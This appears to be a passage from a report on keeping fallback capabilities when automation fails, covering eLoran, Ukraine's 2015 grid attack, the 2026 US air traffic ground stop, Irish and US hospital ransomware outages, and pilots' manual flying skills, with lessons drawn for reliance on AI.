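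The Ministry of Defence is working on a separate eLoran system that forces could take to a war zone. In May 2026 it gave a team led by the defence company QinetiQ a two-year, £6 million contract to design the system, according to ADS's *MoD awards £6m eLoran concept contract to Team Elaris* (2026). The contract does not pay for the national transmitters.

Receivers are also scarce. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology bought prototype timing receivers in January 2026, it named Chronos Technology in *eLoran Timing Receivers* (2026) as the only supplier developing a suitable one. In 2006, Parkinson's panel had found several small companies ready to make combined GPS and eLoran receivers if there were enough customers.

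### What closing Loran saved

FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) objected that the $190 million the White House expected to save over five years left out the cost of closure. The Coast Guard had given Parkinson's panel an estimate of $146 million for decommissioning the old stations. If the government had done all of that work within the five years, the net saving would have been only $44 million. Finishing eLoran would have cost $143 million, slightly less than decommissioning, so the panel called the upgrade free.

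That was too generous. The stations also had a repair backlog of $289 million, most of it in Alaska, and cost $37 million a year to run. The panel hoped to cut running costs to about $15 million by leaving most stations unstaffed.

Rebuilding the system may not have been much more expensive than keeping it. For the continental United States alone, the panel's figures come to $155 million for upgrades, four new transmitters and repairs, plus $300 million for twenty years of running costs at $15 million a year, or around $455 million in total. In testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Faga (2015) gave a rough estimate in the same range, several hundred million dollars to build a continental system and run it for twenty years. A few months before the testimony, however, Congress had stopped the Coast Guard from dismantling the old sites, which would have made rebuilding cheaper.

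Meanwhile the government avoided running costs of between $210 million and $518 million over the fourteen years from 2010 to 2023, depending on whether the staff cuts would have worked. On these figures the main drawback of closing Loran was the years without a backup, and how serious that is depends on what happens in those years. The British Government estimates that losing satellite navigation for one day would cost the UK £1.4 billion. The initial £71 million is 5 per cent of that, so it would be worth spending to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of one such day, if eLoran prevented all the damage. It could do that only if the affected users had receivers.

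### Why the skill returned first

A navy can order its schools to restore a course in celestial navigation. In this case, the Chief of Naval Operations required the course, the textbook was in print, the sextants were in storage, and another academy had a teacher. A single trained navigator is useful from the first voyage, whether or not other ships have one.

Navigating by Loran requires at least three stations covering the same area, and every user needs a receiver. The network is paid for from one budget, but it benefits shipping, aviation, telephone companies and the armed forces. Parkinson's panel observed that no single group of users could justify keeping eLoran for itself, though all of them together might. This helps to explain how a department could endorse the system one year and stop paying for it the next.

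Most of the British delay has come from decision-making rather than construction. Nearly eight years passed between the end of the trial service and the 2023 plan, and the government expected another three and a half years to pass before it signed a contract. Under the 2025 timetable, building the network would then take less than four years. Parkinson's panel thought the United States could have had eLoran working in under three years, starting from a mostly complete system.

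The comparison also makes the skill look easier to restore than it is, because the academy restored only three hours of theory. Training every watch officer to find a position within 1.5 miles, and keeping them at that standard, would be a much larger job. Britain could have claimed an equally quick return of Loran by counting the signal from Anthorn, which never stopped.

### The case for the closures

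In 2010, Loran-C was a poor backup. It was accurate only to a quarter of a nautical mile, which was not good enough for entering a harbour, and hardly anyone still had a receiver. Aircraft had other radio beacons, ships had radar, buoys and harbour pilots, and telephone networks had local clocks, although some kept good time for only seconds or hours. Even Parkinson's panel thought the risk to life from GPS interference was probably low. The White House argued that closing Loran-C did not prevent anyone from building a national backup later, and the British programme suggests that a country can start again.

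Cutting the navigation course was also defensible. Midshipmen have limited hours, few of them would ever need a sextant, and the other academies could still teach it.

Closing Loran-C therefore seems reasonable given what officials knew at the time. Abandoning eLoran when it was 70 per cent complete is harder to defend. The White House justified the closure partly by the small number of users, but a backup will have few users while the main system works, so that number is a poor measure of its value in an emergency. The lack of receivers was a stronger objection, because eLoran would have been useless in an outage to anyone without one. The government could have tested that objection by committing to the system for fifteen or twenty years and seeing whether manufacturers built receivers, as the panel had recommended.

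### How far this applies to AI

The sextant is an easier skill to revive than many that AI might replace. The method barely changes, so an old textbook is still correct, and only the almanac has to be replaced each year. A ten-year-old manual for preparing tax returns or prescribing drugs would be wrong in places and would need updating before staff could rely on it. The Navy could also get help from the academy at Kings Point, which had kept teaching celestial navigation. If every firm in a profession adopts AI within the same few years, there may be no similar institution to ask for help.

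Loran is more like work that several organisations do together. At the end of 2015, Britain still had a working transmitter but no neighbouring transmitters to use it with. Similarly, if hospitals and insurers both came to use AI to write and check claims, retraining a hospital's clerks to prepare claims by hand would help only if the insurers still had people to read them.

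## Running Ukraine's grid and US air traffic without their networks

Large organisations rarely have a backup as independent of their main system as a sextant is of GPS. In December 2015 attackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by operating switches by hand. In November 2026 a fault in a US communications network led officials to stop nearly all departing flights for almost five hours, and airlines needed about three days to recover. In both cases people suddenly had to do skilled work without a network they normally relied on, though neither was a failure of AI.

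### What a grid control room does

A distribution company takes electricity from high-voltage transmission lines and delivers it to homes and businesses. At its substations, transformers lower the voltage and circuit breakers connect or disconnect each line. A breaker is a large switch that can safely interrupt a heavy current.

Dispatchers in a control room monitor the grid on screens. Sensors show which breakers are open and how much current each line carries, and a dispatcher can open or close a breaker many kilometres away. If a falling tree brings down a line, the dispatcher disconnects the damaged section and, where possible, reroutes power to the customers beyond it. Dispatchers also confirm that a line is dead before a repair crew touches it.

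Without remote control, a crew has to drive to the substation, check the position of each breaker and report it by phone or radio. The dispatcher decides which breakers to close and in what order, and the crew closes them using the controls on site. This is slow, but it needs little equipment beyond the breakers, a vehicle and a phone or radio.

### The blackout of December 2015

The main public account of the attack is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway. They wrote it for SANS, a US cyber-security training institute, and E-ISAC, a centre through which North American power companies share warnings.

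Kyivoblenergo, which supplies the region around Kyiv, lost 30 substations for about three hours, starting at about 3:35 p.m. on 23 December. The company's first notices suggested that about 80,000 customers had lost power. The attackers had also hit two other regional companies that afternoon, and about 225,000 customers lost power in total.

The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for months, and they opened the breakers through the companies' own control systems. They also disabled some of the devices that carried commands to the substations, so dispatchers could not close the breakers again from their desks. The attackers further hampered the response by tying up a call centre with bogus calls and cutting backup power to two of the three control centres, according to Kim Zetter's *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (2016) in Wired.

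All three companies switched to manual operation and sent crews to the substations. Zetter reported that power returned everywhere within one to six hours. But more than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working, and staff still had to operate some breakers by hand, so they would have had to drive out again to deal with any new fault at those substations.

The fallback worked largely because the controls at the substations did not depend on the disabled network and the companies had people who knew how to use them. The attackers had opened switches but had not destroyed transformers or lines, so restoring power mostly meant closing the switches again. Lee, Assante and Conway rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers.

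The number of substations mattered too. Suppose a crew needs an hour to reach a substation, check it and restore supply. Ten crews could then restore 30 substations in three hours, but they would need 30 hours to restore 300, however skilled they were.

### Would a more automated grid have recovered more slowly?

Zetter cited experts who thought the United States might have fared worse, because many of its grid control systems had no manual backup.

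A company that can operate every substation from one room needs fewer people in the field, and those who remain get less practice at switching by hand. Bainbridge described the same loss of practice in automated plants. If the company also buys equipment that staff can operate only through software, a crew may arrive at a substation and find nothing it can operate by hand.

But one blackout is weak evidence about whether less automated grids recover faster, because the same attack didn't hit a more automated grid. A breaker can have both remote and local controls. American crews also switch equipment by hand after storms, and utilities lend each other staff for large repairs. A highly automated company with good local controls and many trained crews could plausibly recover faster than one with older equipment and few crews.

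The Ukrainian companies were themselves automated enough for an intruder to open their breakers remotely. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that automation slows recovery if the owner uses it as a reason to remove local controls or the people who can work them.

The broader claim nonetheless influenced American law. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2016, citing Ukraine's manual equipment as a reason the attack had not done more harm. Congress passed it in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act required the Department of Energy to run a two-year pilot in its national laboratories with companies that volunteered. Researchers were to look for new kinds of vulnerability and study ways to isolate the most critical systems, including by using analogue devices and physical controls.

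The Act's best-known product was the *National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy*, which the Department of Energy published in June 2022. A working group set up by the Act helped to develop it. Under the strategy, engineers should assume that an intruder may get into the software, and design equipment so that an intrusion cannot cause the worst outcomes. For example, a mechanical valve that releases excess pressure works whatever command the computer sends. Operators should also plan for running in a degraded state, which may include manual operation.

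This advice is sensible, but it does not require any utility to keep manual controls. It also does not measure how quickly crews could restore an American grid by hand, which is the question the Ukrainian blackout raised. A utility could investigate this by disabling remote control of a few substations during a drill and timing its crews.

### A flood of messages on the air traffic network

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs 22 regional centres that guide aircraft between airports. Their controllers talk to pilots through radio transmitters that are often far from the centre and linked to it by telecommunications lines, as Bohrer and D'Innocenzio explained in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (2026). The lines belong to a national network that the contractor L3Harris has operated since 2002. The network also carries radar, weather and flight data, according to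 Airways' *Explained*.

The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 13 November 2026. Messages flooded the network, with over 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Controllers intermittently lost radio communications and radar feeds, and the FAA stopped departures across the country. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford later said that up to 17 of the 22 regional centres were affected, not all of them as first reported.

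NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) summarised the fuller account that Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician had tried and failed to install new equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a change from copper to fibre-optic lines. The contractor tried again on 13 November, but an unnoticed fault in the main fibre line kept the new device from configuring properly. The technician forced the change through, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line that flooded the wider network.

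L3Harris, by contrast, said two types of router were incompatible and the recent copper-to-fibre upgrade had made the problem worse, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise replied that its new device was not a router and had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it. The government said 68 similar installations had caused no trouble, Burke reported in *L3Harris Technologies* (2026). Bedford described both a bad installation and a design flaw that appeared only when three elements combined.

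These explanations may all be partly right, because a hidden incompatibility could have been harmless until someone forced an installation on a faulty line. Each party also has a reason to favour its own version. The companies want to avoid blame, and the administration, which at first stressed the age of the equipment, was asking Congress for another $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. Officials found no evidence of a cyber-attack, and Microsoft said there was no indication of a link to its own outage the day before.

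### Whether the backup radios failed

Anonymous controllers claimed early on that backup radios had also failed, but the official accounts do not confirm this. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA had not lost all radar or telecommunications, and the backup in Bedford's testimony was a copper telecommunications line, not a radio.

The claim is technically plausible. If a spare transmitter depends on the same congested network as the main one, it protects the centre against a broken transmitter but not against a network fault. Whether this happened, and at how many centres, remains unconfirmed.

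Even without the radios, the copper line is a good example of common-mode failure. A second line protects well against a severed cable, but a flood of messages can spread along any line that still works. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, told Bohrer and D'Innocenzio that this failure was unusual because it did not stay local.

When one air traffic centre fails, surrounding centres can take over its airspace. They did this for just over two weeks after a contractor set fire to equipment at Chicago's regional centre in September 2014. With up to 17 of 22 centres having trouble at once, few could have helped a neighbour in this way.

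The FAA also has little prospect of returning to the older network. L3Harris suspended installations of the new devices on 17 November, but Airways noted that a safety review had warned in 2023 that telephone companies were withdrawing support for the older technology. Bedford told Congress that staff sometimes 3D-print replacement parts for obsolete machines. Old equipment can lose its suppliers while still in daily use. The FAA had completed 3,700 conversions from copper to fibre and had 1,500 left, which it has to make while controllers are using the network.

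### Stopping flights is safe

A *safe state* is a condition in which a failed system can no longer cause the harm its designers fear most. For an aircraft that has not taken off, staying on the ground is a safe state. *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)* of the FAA's rules for controllers describes a ground stop as one of the most restrictive ways of managing traffic and requires staff to explore alternatives first.

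Aircraft already in the air had no such option, so they needed some continued service until they landed. Duffy said they landed safely, using well-known procedures. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio listed tools that can help when communications fail: direct radio contact between aircraft, onboard equipment that warns pilots of nearby planes, and coloured light signals from control towers. The fault was on the ground, so manual flying was not the issue.

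The ground stop also helped these aircraft because, with almost no departures, every landing left controllers with fewer planes to handle through an unreliable network. The FAA allowed only a few flights to leave, most of them international (Vasile, *Duffy, Mullin to Speak on Groundings, Communications Outage*, 2026).

This was a reasonable decision, but it did not provide fallback capacity for the people waiting to depart, most of whom had no service for nearly five hours. An organisation that can stop safely may wrongly assume that it can also work without its normal system.

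### Why the airlines needed days

The FAA was back at full operations on Saturday, according to *FAA back at "full operations" after Friday outage, Transportation Sec. says* (Phifer, 2026), but the airlines were not. The tracking company FlightAware counted 9,201 cancellations on Friday, 6,698 on Saturday and at least 1,956 by Sunday evening, according to *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'* (Bilin Lin, 2026). That makes about 17,850 flights within, into or out of the United States, though airlines would have cancelled some of them anyway.

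An aircraft usually flies several routes in a day. If it cannot leave Denver for Chicago, it also cannot make its next flight from Chicago to Boston. Its crew is stuck in Denver too, and may reach the legal limit on working hours before the plane can depart. When the FAA lifted the ground stop, airlines had to rebuild their schedules around where their planes and crews were.

Ground crews also had to refuel, clean and load each aircraft, and often coordinated with radios, paper and spreadsheets. Javier Vidal, who runs the software company Moonware, told Lin that during a large disruption, crews may not know which jobs a plane still needs. Managers typically assign workers by scheduled arrival times, so when one aircraft is late and another early, the same worker may have to be at both at once.

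Vidal sells software to replace these methods, so he has a reason to blame them. Better software would probably have shortened some turnarounds, but it could not have moved an aircraft from Denver to Chicago during the ground stop. The crews use paper every day and still struggled, perhaps because it works for a few late planes but not for hundreds.

### Fast service or a fast repair

The two recoveries ran in opposite orders.

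| | Ukraine, 2015 | United States, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What stopped | Power to about 225,000 customers | Nearly all departing flights |
| How long it stopped | One to six hours | Nearly five hours |
| When customers had normal service | The same day | After about three days |
| When the operator had normal control | Not fully after two months | The next day |

Ukraine's crews could restore service before anyone repaired the control system because the breakers had independent local controls. American air traffic controllers had no comparable way to work without their network. Pilots' own equipment did not depend on the network and could help aircraft avoid each other and land, but it could not organise thousands of new departures.

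Extra staff would also have made more difference in Ukraine than in the US. Another crew could have driven to another substation, and in the following months the companies could use more labour to make up for the missing remote control. In the US, more controllers at a regional centre would not have restored its link to the transmitters. The airlines could have used more ground staff once flights resumed, but only at the airports where the aircraft were.

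The largest difference is that each manual action restored more service on Ukraine's grid than in US air traffic. If Kyivoblenergo's first figures were right, its 30 substations supplied an average of about 2,700 customers each (80,000 ÷ 30), so a single visit could restore full service to thousands of people. The utility also had no backlog of undelivered power to clear. Every flight needs its own aircraft, crew, ground work and attention from controllers, and passengers from flights that didn't run on Friday were still waiting on Saturday.

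Most office work that AI might take over resembles handling flights. A clerk who processes an insurance claim by hand finishes only that claim, while others keep arriving. Ukraine's six-hour recovery is reassuring for an institution only if it has an equivalent to closing a breaker, a simple manual action that restores service to many people at once.

In both cases, people also made most of the decisions, while the network carried information and commands. Ukrainian dispatchers still understood their grid after they lost control of it, and American controllers still knew how to separate aircraft. If an AI system has been making the decisions and it fails, staff lose its decisions as well as the connection, and they may have forgotten how to make those decisions themselves or never learned.

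The problem of common-mode failure applies more directly to AI. An office might name a second AI model as its backup without noticing that both models run in the same data centre, or keep its manual procedures in files that staff open through the same login system as the AI. L3Harris spent years testing its network equipment and still missed such a link, so reviewing a list of backups will not reliably reveal them. A drill that cuts off the whole shared system, including the network and logins, would be a better test than one that only closes the AI program.

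## Hospitals that returned to paper

Hospitals go back to paper records when their computers fail, usually for a few hours. In May 2021, however, a criminal cyberattack led Ireland's public health service to switch off all its computer systems, and restoring them took more than four months. In the United States, researchers have linked similar attacks to extra deaths among patients who were already in hospital.

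Much of the work that these hospitals moved to paper was skilled professional work with information. The comparison with AI is therefore closer than it was for the power grid, although none of the hospitals lost an AI system.

### One blood test on paper

An electronic health record stores a patient's history, test results, prescriptions and appointments. It also carries messages between departments, such as a doctor's request for a scan and the radiologist's report. When a hospital loses the system, staff can't look up patients' records or share new information in the usual way.

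Other equipment can stop too. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a 2026 review, collected reports of failures in the pneumatic tubes that carry specimens, in networked fridges for blood products, and in paging and door-access systems. Some staff lost track of patients inside the hospital because the bed-monitoring system failed. Many of these reports come from social media, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. In a better-documented case, Dax hospital in France cancelled operations because it tracked sterilisation digitally and could no longer confirm that its instruments were sterile.

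A routine blood test shows where the delays and errors come from. In this hypothetical example, based on the methods hospitals have used during real failures, a doctor wants to check the kidneys of a patient with an infection.

1. The doctor writes the patient's details and the test on a form. If nobody can look up her record number, she gets a temporary one, which someone will later have to match to her real record.
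2. A nurse labels the tube by hand, and both wait for a runner to take them to the laboratory. They may get separated on the way.
3. Laboratory staff type in the details. They also have to check that the tube matches the form, which the computer normally does.
4. The analyser works as fast as ever, but someone has to write out the result and another runner has to find the patient, who may have changed wards.
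5. The doctor reads the result without the patient's earlier ones. It may look alarming but be normal for her.

A large English hospital more or less returned to paper for three weeks in 2016, after its pathology system failed. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues interviewed 16 of its staff for *What are the implications for patient safety and experience...* (2021). A nurse told patients to expect to wait six to eight hours for blood results, instead of up to two. A consultant pathologist described a patient who was treated unnecessarily, but not harmed, because staff had missed a check that the computer usually made.

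The laboratory normally processed about 2,000 samples a day. Even three extra minutes of writing and typing per sample would add 100 hours of work a day, or more than twelve eight-hour shifts. Extra staff were hard to find because pathology is specialised, so the hospital told doctors to request only urgent tests.

### Ireland switches off its computers

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with about 130,000 staff, 54 acute hospitals and more than 1,000 software applications. Early on 14 May 2021, an attacker who had been inside its network for eight weeks set off *ransomware*, software that locks an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand payment to release them. The HSE switched off all its IT systems to contain the damage. The fullest account is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE commissioned.

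Emergency care continued, but 31 of the 54 acute hospitals announced cancellations that morning, and all five public radiotherapy centres stopped treatment. Email and networked phones were down, so staff used mobile phones, fax machines, WhatsApp and personal email accounts. Runners carried samples and results, and whiteboards replaced the software that tracked beds.

Hospitals could not see who was due to arrive. One hospital could identify appointments only if patients brought their letters. Some hospitals told patients to come unless they heard otherwise, while others told them to stay at home unless asked. One surgeon rang a family doctor to ask where a patient was, not knowing that the patient had already had the operation.

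The Irish Government refused to pay the ransom, but six days after the attack the criminals released the key to unlock the files. Even with the key, only about half of the applications were working a month after the attack. By 21 September the HSE had restored 1,075 of the 1,087 applications. PwC thought that recovery would very probably have taken much longer without the key, and that some data would have been permanently lost.

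Hospitals then had to enter the paper records into the restored systems, and some hired extra people to do it. PwC thought some of these records were likely to be duplicate, incomplete or wrong. Moore, Khurshid and colleagues ran focus groups with 36 health workers for *A resilient workforce* (2023), and one employee estimated that digital productivity was still 30 per cent down four to five months after the attack.

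### Staff who had never used paper

Many staff in the focus groups' services had only ever recorded care on a computer, an example of never-skilling. This was fairly easy to fix because experienced colleagues designed paper forms and taught the others to use them. Ireland was lucky that enough people who remembered working on paper were still in their jobs. PwC noted that staff new to paper could still miss information because the layout was unfamiliar.

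Services that had never stopped using paper coped best. They didn't have to switch back to it. One community worker called the effect on them "negligible", and another said staff in residential homes had more time to sit and talk to residents. But these services also tended to be less urgent than acute hospitals, so paper was not the only reason they had an easier time. PwC recommended better computer systems with stronger backups, and did not conclude that hospitals should have stayed on paper. That seems right, since staying on paper would have meant slower work every day to protect against a rare failure.

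Radiotherapy departments have commonly gone paperless because planning a treatment produces so much image data, as *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* explains in its account of the Irish cyberattack. Hospitals could not safely continue a course of treatment without the patient's plan. Some had new images taken at private hospitals, and clinicians reconstructed some very high-dose treatments from memory. One clinician told Moore and colleagues of still waking at four in the morning "in a cold sweat about what we did".

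### What the continuity plans had assumed

PwC's review also covered downtime procedures, examining the plans of the HSE and of a sample of nine hospitals and two community health organisations. The HSE had planned for storms, pandemics, serious accidents and terrorism, all of which bring in more patients, but it assumed in these plans that its computers would keep working.

Some hospitals had procedures for losing a computer system, and their clinicians had rehearsed the switch to paper, but they had usually prepared to lose only one system for a short time. Maternity hospitals had planned for a brief interruption to their electronic records, such as an upgrade. Moore and colleagues found that backup systems held basic patient data for only the last 7 to 15 days, and that these data soon became useless.

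Other hospitals could not read their plans because they had no printed copies. Printing them beforehand would have prevented this common-mode failure at almost no cost. The HSE avoided another common-mode failure because it had made its public website less dependent on its own network after earlier computer failures. It could therefore still publish instructions for staff, many of whom had no working email.

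The HSE had held drills for extreme weather and infectious disease, but PwC found no evidence that the HSE's national crisis team had ever rehearsed losing critical systems. It was also unclear who had the authority to do what. Some hospitals complained that the HSE had disconnected national systems without considering which local services depended on them.

Existing continuity rules had not produced working fallbacks. The HSE had adopted a business continuity policy in 2016, but nobody was responsible for checking whether hospitals followed it. Its agreements with hospitals implied that they would keep services running but did not require them to show that they could. The HSE was also subject to a European Union directive on the security of essential services' networks. A later section discusses this directive and other general continuity rules.

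PwC recommended annual exercises and workarounds that could last several weeks. Scantlebury and colleagues went further and suggested that hospitals deliberately take systems down to test their backups. This carries some risk to patients, which a hospital could limit by starting with one ward and keeping the system ready to switch back on.

### Admissions and deaths after attacks on US hospitals

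PwC could not measure how the Irish attack had affected patients because many records were incomplete and Covid-19 was also disrupting care. Moore and colleagues reported no evidence that care in the immediate aftermath had harmed patients, but this is only mildly reassuring, because staff feared they had lost track of some people who needed to be seen.

Better estimates come from the United States. An early version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, matched 74 ransomware attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The study compared each attacked hospital with others in the same state, excluding its neighbours because they might have taken its patients. As a check, it also compared each attacked hospital with hospitals that suffered an attack more than five weeks later.

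In the first week, emergency visits, admissions and outpatient visits fell by 17 to 25 per cent, then recovered within two to three weeks. Arrivals by ambulance fell by 26 per cent. About the same number of clinicians were treating fewer people. Working on paper presumably slowed them down, but hospitals also chose to send ambulances elsewhere, and the study does not separate the two effects.

To estimate the attack's effect on deaths, the researchers looked at patients who were in hospital on the day staff discovered it. These patients tend to be sicker than those who left earlier, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the harm. The researchers therefore subtracted the equivalent difference in death rates at the comparison hospitals. For example, if the death rates for patients who had left earlier and those still in hospital were 4 and 6 per cent at the comparison hospitals,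 but 4 and 7 per cent at the attacked hospital, the researchers would attribute the extra percentage point to the attack.

| Patients and comparison | Extra deaths in hospital per 100 patients | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already admitted, compared with hospitals in the same state | 0.77 | 21% |
| Already admitted, compared with hospitals attacked later | 1.2 | 36% |
| Already admitted, 31 most disruptive attacks | 1.28 to 1.87 | 36 to 55% |
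| Admitted during the first week of an attack | 0.43 to 0.54 | 13 to 15% |

The 21 per cent estimate was not quite statistically significant. If attacks had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100, and the usual threshold is 5. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) later published a revised version in an economics journal. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives an increase of 34 to 38 per cent, close to the larger estimate in the early version.

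The choice of comparison hospitals therefore matters a lot. Attacked hospitals were busier and less often rural than those never attacked, which is a reason to compare them with hospitals attacked later. But most attacks came in 2020 and 2021, near the end of the data, which left fewer suitable hospitals to compare. Deaths seem likely to have increased, especially since the increase was larger in the most disruptive attacks, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

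The early version found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, and the reason is unclear. Some patients who would otherwise have died soon after going home may have died in hospital instead, perhaps because working on paper delayed their discharge. Or there may have been a real increase that was harder to detect among the larger number of deaths over a month.

The estimated number of deaths is small. SecureWorld (2024), a trade publication, reported the researchers' estimate that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That averages less than one death per attack, but the estimate excludes patients with other insurance.

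### Neighbours with working computers

McGlave and colleagues also studied the hospitals near the attacked ones, which took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and found no increase in deaths among those hospitals' own patients. American patients could therefore go to another hospital with working computers, which was a better fallback than paper.

Public hospitals in Ireland could not send patients to another public hospital with normal service, because the HSE had shut down its systems nationwide, although private hospitals treated some cancer patients. US air traffic controllers had the same difficulty when most of their regional centres lost communications at the same time. Hospitals that all buy the same AI product would face it too if the supplier withdrew the product from everyone on the same day.

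### Preparation since 2021

Ireland appears to be better prepared than it was, though perhaps not well enough for another outage lasting months. In July 2024 the Mater hospital in Dublin lost its patient record system. Saha (2024) reports in *Mater hospital warned of fatal technical failure following summer IT outage* that the hospital cancelled operations and advised people not to come to its emergency department. A technical failure, not an attack, caused the outage, and critical parts of the ageing system no longer had technical support.

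The Mater hospital had emergency ID numbers ready for tracking patients on paper, and it bought a messaging system so that staff could communicate without breaking data rules. During the 2021 cyberattack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), many staff had to improvise both. But according to the Mater's reports on its own failure, manual working would not be sustainable beyond one to two weeks, and lost paper files put patients at significant risk. After the 2021 attack, the HSE took a month to restore about half of its applications.

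*Strengthening our cyber future*, HSE's account of its 2026 security conference, reports that the health service had made progress in governance, training and detecting attacks, and was seeking suppliers to improve its response to incidents. These measures should make a long outage less likely, but they are not evidence that a ward could cope with one. Timing a ward's blood tests during a drill would be better evidence.

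### Lost data and lost skill

Only some of this harm came from lost skill, and in Ireland hardly any of it did. Radiotherapy staff there still knew how to treat cancer but had lost their patients' plans. A doctor who cannot see a patient's history may make a worse decision without having lost any skill. An institution can largely prevent this kind of harm by keeping copies of records that do not depend on the main network. One hospital worker told Moore and colleagues that their service now always has a copy of the chart available.

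The English pathology failure is more informative about skill, because junior and senior doctors lost access to the same test results. Consultants were mostly untroubled. Several said they had trained before doctors could order large batteries of tests, so they went back to examining patients and using their judgement. Junior doctors struggled, which looks like never-skilling.

But the junior doctors' main example was about missing data. They gave some patients intravenous fluids that may have been unnecessary, because they could not see whether an abnormal result was usual for that patient. Consultants also had the authority to decide that a test was not needed, and the junior doctors said that some consultants were uneasy too. Nobody measured whose decisions were better, so the consultants may have been more confident without being more accurate.

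The American death estimates combine the effects of lost data, lost skill and broken equipment. The increase was larger among patients already in hospital than among those who arrived during the first week. The same staff were treating both groups on paper, but the patients already in hospital were partway through treatment, and staff could not open the computer records of it. This suggests that lost data did more harm than lost skill, but the evidence is weak because hospitals were turning ambulances away and the new arrivals may have differed in other ways.

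If a hospital withdrew an AI tool that reads scans or suggests diagnoses, staff would probably still have the scans and records but would have to supply the judgement themselves. Studies of endoscopists who used AI are a more direct test of whether staff lose that judgement than these outages are. The outages better show how much manual work slows a service down and how quickly veterans can teach a simple method to people who never learned it. A ransomware attack on a hospital that relied on AI could take away both the records and the AI, leaving staff to make unfamiliar decisions about patients whose histories they could not see.

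## Airline pilots and manual flying

Tests of lost skill can be better controlled with airline pilots than they were in the hospital outages, because researchers can put pilots in a simulator, switch off one automatic system at a time and count the mistakes.

### What the automation does

An airliner has several layers of automation. The *flight director* calculates how the pilot should steer and shows this on the instruments. The *autopilot* moves the controls, and the *autothrottle* sets the engine power. The *flight management computer* stores the whole route as a list of points, each with a course, altitude and speed. It tracks the aircraft's position, calculates times and fuel, and switches to the next point automatically. A separate warning system monitors the instruments and engines for failures.

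The first three mostly replace work pilots would otherwise do with their hands and eyes. The flight computer and the warning system replace the thinking needed to know where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether an instrument is wrong.

Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots use automation 90 per cent of the time, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a US government audit. On a two-hour flight, that would leave 12 minutes of flying by hand. But the officials had no industry-wide data to check the estimate, and only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Pilots presumably fly a smaller share of long flights by hand, since they do so mainly just after take-off and just before landing.

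### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, mostly in automated aircraft. They flew into Memphis, which most of them did not know. A second pilot carried out their requests but did not point out their mistakes.

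The first test measured hand control. Pilots followed a route with the autopilot on, then by hand with help from the flight director and autothrottle, then by hand using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

The pilots did fairly well. Using only the basic instruments, they missed 15 per cent of assigned speeds and 10 per cent of assigned altitudes while arriving in the Memphis area, compared with 8 and 2 per cent on autopilot. These differences were not statistically significant. Pilots had more trouble when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and autothrottle but only 2 of 32 without them. Flying with some of the automation may therefore be harder than flying with none.

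In the second test, pilots flew without the flight computer. They had to navigate with radio beacons on the ground, as they had all learned to do early in their training.

| Task without the flight computer | Significant errors |
| --- | --- |
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
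| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

The pilots could still work the beacon equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four of them read a descent off the chart, said it aloud and then did not carry it out. The altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet. All but one pilot made at least one of these errors.

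For the third test, the researchers secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many still flew at the wrong altitude or speed. When the altimeter lagged, twelve pilots strayed from their altitude, including all five who did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit. When the researchers blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down enough to set off the stall warning, which signals that the wings are close to losing lift. Half of them set it off four or more times.

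The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. In the hand-control test, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 7 per cent of the time on the basic instruments. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, a correlation that accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation between pilots. This suggests that pilots may keep their navigation skills by following along as the computer works, though it is unclear which causes which.

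Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots' hand control lasts well but their thinking skills fade. A 1971 experiment they cite found the same pattern in trained pilots who stopped flying altogether for four months.

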